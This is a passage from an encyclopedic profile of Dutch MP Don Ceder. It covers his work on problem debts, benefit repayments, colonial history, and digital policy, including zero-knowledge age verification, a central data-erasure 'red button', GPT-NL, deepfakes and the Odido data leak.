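The House has had less success with the payment companies. In February 2025 its members held a round-table discussion that included Klarna, a large buy-now-pay-later company, and debated the industry the next day. Inge van Dijk of the CDA said Klarna had carried on as before after earlier talks and was in effect laughing at them. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Aanpak van de incasso-industrie* (2025), Ceder agreed but accepted that the state secretary could not produce a law within a week. He also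 noted that European legislation was due in 2026.

Ceder has since set out his ideas at greater length in an initiative note, a policy paper in which a member puts proposals to the House and the government. He submitted the *Initiatiefnota van het lid Ceder*, on solving and preventing problem debts, during a debate on the social affairs budget. In a letter on debt collection, published in June by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026), the government thanked him for the note and promised a separate reply because it covered much more than collection. It also said it was meeting his request to press ahead with a collective repayment plan and a duty of care for bailiffs, though it was still working these measures out three years after his plan.

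### Repaying benefits

Ceder also worked on a bill to let municipalities be more lenient when someone on social assistance makes a mistake. The law obliges municipalities to reclaim money from recipients who did not report something they should have. They can make an exception for "urgent reasons", but judges have interpreted these so narrowly that they hardly ever apply. The explanation of the bill's first version on Internetconsultatie.nl, the government's consultation site, cites a 2019 court case about a woman whose mother regularly gave her some groceries. The municipality wanted more than 7,000 euros back.

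The sponsors wanted municipalities to judge in each case whether a repayment was proportionate. They later widened the bill to cover the UWV, which pays unemployment and disability benefits, and the SVB, which pays state pensions. One respondent on Internetconsultatie.nl endorsed the aim, and the association of municipalities had complained that the law left too little room for individual circumstances. One disadvantage of more discretion is that two municipalities may treat the same mistake differently.

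VNG Realisatie, the association's implementation arm, examined the practical consequences for municipalities in *Uitvoeringstoets maatwerk bij terugvordering* (2023). In the spring of 2025, Ceder tried to get a similar rule into a government bill, which suggests that the earlier bill had still not become law. In *Amendement van het lid Ceder c.s.* (2025), he proposed that municipalities weigh the harm to the recipient against the purpose of a fine or repayment.

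### Colonial history in 2026

On 16 June 2026 the House passed a motion asking the government to fly the flag on ministries and other state buildings on 1 July for Keti Koti, a festival of Surinamese origin that celebrates the end of slavery. Drimble's *Kamermeerderheid* (2026) attributes the motion to D66, the ChristenUnie and DENK but does not name the members who signed it. Ceder probably signed for the ChristenUnie, because the history of slavery is one of his subjects.

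Five days later Prime Minister Rob Jetten apologised to the Moluccan community at the unveiling of a national monument on the Lloydkade, a quay in Rotterdam. The community's first members were mostly soldiers of the Dutch colonial army and their families. The state brought them from Indonesia in 1951 for what they expected to be a short stay, then discharged the soldiers. According to Drimble's *Ceder (CU): excuses Jetten zijn historisch markeringspunt* (2026), Ceder called the apology a historic marker. This reaction does not show that he helped bring the apology about.

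## Spokesman on digital affairs

Ceder was already submitting motions on digital policy in 2022, and that November he called for a ban on TikTok. Since then he has worked mostly on the problem that website operators rarely know whether a visitor is a child. In 2024 he and NSC MP Jesse Six Dijkstra asked the government to arrange age verification, which means checking that users are old enough for a service with a stronger method than asking them to type in a date of birth. The House agreed to their request.

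Progress was slow, and on 1 April 2025 the two members submitted an initiative note, *Initiatiefnota van de leden Ceder en Six Dijkstra over online kinderrechten* (Ceder and Six Dijkstra, 2025), which applied the United Nations convention on the rights of the child to the internet. They argued that the state protects children from gambling, violence and harmful material in the physical world but much less online, where companies earn more the longer a child keeps watching. They wrote that children "are not the user, they are the product". The House had recently adopted a motion they co-signed, which called for the Netherlands to pursue enforceable minimum ages for social media in Europe with like-minded countries.

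The note contains six requests. The first two are for a trial of age verification and for a "red button" to erase personal data. The others concern places where young people can meet, simpler phones, AI as a source of reliable news, and a say for children in digital policy.

### The evidence on screen time

Ceder and Six Dijkstra draw on the American author Jonathan Haidt, who links screen time to the declining mental health of teenage girls in *The Anxious Generation*. They also report the main criticism of the book, that Haidt used data selectively and treated correlations as causes. They concede that the influence of screen time on children's well-being is ambiguous and that a direct effect is hard to prove. Researchers do not agree on when smartphone use becomes a problem.

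They then cite a more cautious American study, which found a significant negative effect on children's psychosocial development only at five or more hours of mobile screen time a day. A survey by the media company Mediahuis put the average for Dutch people aged 15 to 21 at 5.4 hours. Ceder and Six Dijkstra conclude from this that more than half of teenagers and young adults would be in the danger zone, but that does not follow from an average. If six in ten people spend 4 hours a day on their phones and the other four spend 7.5 hours, the average is 5.4 hours, but only four in ten are over the limit. The Dutch group also includes adults, while the American finding was about children.

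In the same Dutch survey, 62 per cent of people aged 15 to 35 called themselves addicted to social media, and 30 per cent felt insecure, sad or depressed after using it. A national health monitor for young people found only 13 per cent at risk of problematic use. According to the Trimbos Institute, which studies mental health and addiction, young people with depressive feelings use social media more, which then makes those feelings worse. If so, using it less would help them, but probably by less than the correlation suggests.

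This weakness matters more for a minimum age for social media than for online age checks on alcohol sales. The law already forbids selling alcohol to minors, so an age check would only enforce that ban. A minimum age for social media would be a new restriction, so the case for it depends much more on how harmful the services are.

### Proving an age without showing a passport

Websites could ask every visitor for a copy of a passport, but adults would then have to identify themselves to gambling and pornography companies. Ceder and Six Dijkstra therefore propose zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique by which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An age check of this kind typically works as follows:

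1. An organisation that already knows the user's date of birth, such as a municipality, confirms it once. It signs the date digitally and sends it to a wallet, an app on the user's phone.
2. The user visits a site with an age limit, and the site asks the wallet whether the user is at least 18.
3. The wallet calculates a proof that it holds a validly signed date of birth and that this date is at least 18 years ago. The proof contains neither the date nor the signature.
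4. The site checks the proof with the municipality's public key, a published code for recognising its signatures, and admits or refuses the user.

The site receives confirmation that the user is old enough and the name of the organisation that vouches for this, but not the user's name, date of birth or document number. The municipality takes no part after the first step, so it does not find out which sites the user visits. Ceder and Six Dijkstra insist on this because they do not want the government to be able to track people either. They cite Yivi, a Dutch open-source wallet, as an existing example of the technique. A child who can unlock a parent's phone and wallet would still pass the check.

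In February 2025 State Secretary Szabó had written that the technique was not yet ready for use. Ceder and Six Dijkstra disputed this and thought a national trial was a good way to find out whether it was ready. They wanted the trial to compare several technologies and consider physical checks for people without digital means. They also asked for a taskforce of officials from all the ministries involved, because the age limits are spread over many laws.

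The government took more than eight months to reply. State Secretary Eddie van Marum set out its position on 19 December 2025 in the *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). He thought age verification could be justified for products that are demonstrably harmful to children, such as alcohol and gambling, which often already have a legal age limit. Social media had no such limit, and he did not yet have a clear answer on whether it needed one. Ceder and Six Dijkstra had written that the Digital Services Act, the European law on online platforms, sets a minimum age of 13 for large platforms. Van Marum correctly pointed out that it sets no minimum age for social media.

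He did not take up the taskforce, but he had asked the research organisation TNO whether the Netherlands could use an age verification app for which the European Commission had published a blueprint in July 2025. He expected the final report in early 2026 and acknowledged that other European countries were further ahead.

In February 2026 the House's digital affairs committee put 33 written questions to the two sponsors. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen* (2026), members asked how the proposed trial would differ from TNO's work, and about people who get around a block on pornography with a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country. They also noted that new alternatives to the restricted apps kept appearing in Australia, and asked whether a single check in the phone's operating system or app store would be better. Ten months after its submission, the note was still at the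 stage of written questions. Ceder was the only one of its two sponsors left in the House. At a committee debate on 2 March, Barbara Kathmann of GroenLinks-PvdA, a joint group of the Greens and Labour, referred to Six Dijkstra as a former member.

A new cabinet had just taken office, and Ceder used that debate to press for a national law. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2026), he complained that the previous state secretary had flatly refused to carry out the motions asking for one. The new coalition wanted a European minimum age of 15 for social media, and State Secretary Aerdts preferred to try the European route for age verification too, because otherwise, she said, children could buy online from Belgium or Germany. Ceder replied that each country sets its own age limits for alcohol and gambling, and that France, Spain and England were already working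 on national rules.

Aerdts was right that a Dutch law would leave a gap at the border. But Ceder was asking for age checks where the Netherlands already has an age limit, which is where Van Marum had thought them easiest to justify. Aerdts promised to look into it and to try to report back to the House before the summer. She said that the government's own digital wallet would not be finished in 2026. Its use will be voluntary, so any age check would need an alternative for people who do not want the wallet.

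Ceder also returned to an earlier motion of his, which the House had adopted, for compulsory age verification of people who advertise sexual services online. The previous cabinet had declined to introduce it because such checks are easy to evade. Ceder answered that an adult can also buy beer for a minor, yet supermarkets still ask for identification. His reply is good for cases where a minor places the advertisement alone, but weaker where a trafficker places it, since he could use an adult's proof of age. A check that hides the user's identity would make this harder to notice.

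### The red button

European privacy law already gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with some exceptions. But they have to approach each company separately, and Ceder and Six Dijkstra argue that the procedure is so complicated that the right remains largely theoretical. With the red button, a person would send one request to a central office, which would forward it to every connected platform. Ceder and Six Dijkstra suggest the interior ministry for this role. The platforms would have to delete the data within the legal deadline. The largest platforms and search engines would have to join, and smaller ones could choose to.

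Everyone could use the button once for free in the year they turn 18, so they can start adult life with a clean slate. The House had already adopted a motion by Ceder along these lines. Further use would cost a small fee, which the two compare to the price of a passport or driving licence. They estimate that setting up the office would cost about 300,000 euros.

One practical difficulty is that the office would have to know which accounts belong to the applicant, although Ceder and Six Dijkstra promise that it would collect no extra personal data. Companies must also normally handle erasure requests for free, so anyone using the button a second time would be paying for convenience. The committee asked whether IT specialists had tested the idea, why it would work better than stronger enforcement by the data protection authority, and whether it would cover data that users cannot see, such as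 records of their behaviour that companies sell on.

Van Marum gave one answer to both the proposal and a motion in which the same two members asked the government to explore easier erasure with other European countries and discuss it with the Dutch data protection authority. He agreed that the right should be easy to use, but noted that the authority already offered explanations and practical tools on its website and that European regulators had started a joint enforcement campaign on erasure in March 2025. He announced no new steps of his own and left improvements to the regulators, though he did not call the motion unnecessary. His answer did not address the main complaint, that people have to repeat their request at every platform.

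In June 2025 Hanneke van der Werf of D66 adopted the idea in her own initiative note on children online, citing Ceder and Six Dijkstra, and proposed making it a legal right for every user.

### Meeting places and simpler phones

Ceder and Six Dijkstra also wanted to give children something to do away from a screen. They borrowed the term "third place" from the sociologist Ray Oldenburg, who used it for places other than home and work where people meet, such as libraries, cafés and churches. They asked the government to declare that every child should have a third place, and to discuss with municipalities how to keep such places open. They expected the declaration to cost nothing. Van Marum shared the aim but pointed out that municipalities are responsible for these services. The committee asked how villages with shrinking populations and small budgets would pay for them.

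The two members also wanted a public norm that children get a smartphone only from a certain age, for example 15. Before that, they would learn with a "dumb phone" that can only call, text and sometimes navigate. The government would help bring parents' groups and suppliers together and mention these phones in its campaigns. Van Marum considered the choice of phone a matter for parents, but agreed to recommend dumb phones as an option on a government-backed website. Committee members asked how much freedom parents would keep and what sources supported the age of 15, for which the note cites no study.

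Ceder and Six Dijkstra proposed spending about 100,000 euros on a summit on children's rights online, with children, parents, experts and technology companies. Van Marum agreed only to discuss with other ministries whether it would add anything. He was more positive about their request to keep consulting the existing youth council on digitalisation, which meets four times a year.

### Artificial intelligence

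In December 2024 Ceder submitted a motion on AI, algorithms and public broadcasting. In the note, which takes the subject further, he and Six Dijkstra write that programs such as ChatGPT make information quicker to find, but also make fake news easier to produce and spread. Young people also increasingly depend on algorithms to select their news. The two consider it unrealistic to restrict AI completely, because people already use it throughout society. They would rather use it to make reliable information easier to find.

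Ceder and Six Dijkstra give GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, as an example. They think public broadcasters could use it to check facts automatically and to present news in forms that suit young people. They also expect it to make Dutch media less dependent on foreign technology companies. The model's developers include TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, which provides IT services to Dutch education and research.

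The argument about dependence is stronger than the one about reliability. Ceder and Six Dijkstra warn that language models can produce text that looks trustworthy but is wrong, and they cite no test in which GPT-NL does better. Their only formal request is for a study of how AI could bring young people reliable news, with GPT-NL as one possibility.

In its reply, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties stressed that media organisations must decide for themselves which technologies they use. It mentioned a subsidy for a project exploring the opportunities of AI, but did not mention GPT-NL. At the debate in March 2026, four other members proposed a motion to make public data more useful for GPT-NL, which Ceder did not sign.

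He raised AI there in another way, asking whether the government would follow Denmark's example and give people copyright over their own body, facial features and voice, which he described as a way to protect bodily integrity. A majority of the House had asked for this before, but the previous cabinet had not wanted it. Such a right would apply to deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people made with AI.

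Sandra Beckerman of the Socialist Party said in the same debate that deepfake pornographic videos of her had been online for two years, even though she had reported them to the police. She quoted the view of Offlimits, an organisation that helps victims of online abuse, that the law is adequate but enforcement is lacking. If Offlimits is right, copyright alone would not remove such videos. It might let victims take action themselves, but they would still have to find the makers or get the websites to respond.

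These are Ceder's own statements. The ChristenUnie's written questions about AI voting aids in February 2026 came from Mirjam Bikker.

### Data leaks, exploitation and TikTok

Much of the debate on 2 March was about the telecom company Odido, from which hackers had stolen the data of more than six million current and former customers. Ceder noted that victims could claim compensation only after someone had misused their data. He wanted the organisation responsible for a leak to pay in advance for precautions such as a new passport. Aerdts said the government did not advise people to replace their passports, because their citizen service number would stay the same and criminals could do little with a passport number alone. Passports are therefore a poor example, but Ceder's proposal could still apply to precautions that do work. He co-signed a motion by Queeny Rajkowski of the VVD for clear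 guidance on what victims of data leaks can do.

He submitted four motions of his own that day. In one, he asked for a plan to move all government websites to a single domain ending, such as .gov.nl, so that people can recognise fake sites. In another, he asked the government to examine with banks and the police how suspicious payments could help expose livestreamed child abuse.

A third motion concerned the Online Outreach Programme, which sought contact online with possible victims of sexual exploitation. The justice ministry had stopped funding it after October 2025. Ceder wanted the government to continue the programme in 2026, consider using unspent money from the justice budget, and look for permanent funding from 2027. The House adopted the motion on 24 March 2026, as the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Begrotingsonderdelen digitalisering* (2026) records. Twelve groups voted for it,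 from the Socialist Party and GroenLinks-PvdA to the SGP and the far-right FVD. The VVD and the far-right PVV voted against. The motion did not itself provide any money.

The fourth motion was about TikTok, which Ceder called his favourite subject. The European Commission had provisionally found that the app's addictive design broke the Digital Services Act. If that finding stood, Ceder wanted the government to state publicly that TikTok was unsafe, particularly for minors and vulnerable adults. This request was much milder than the ban he had called for in 2022, and it was based on a regulator's investigation.

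Ceder also questions the government about what people post on social media. In June 2026 he asked about a news report that hatred of Jews was growing explosively on social media. Justice Minister Van Weel (2026) replied that September in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Ceder*.
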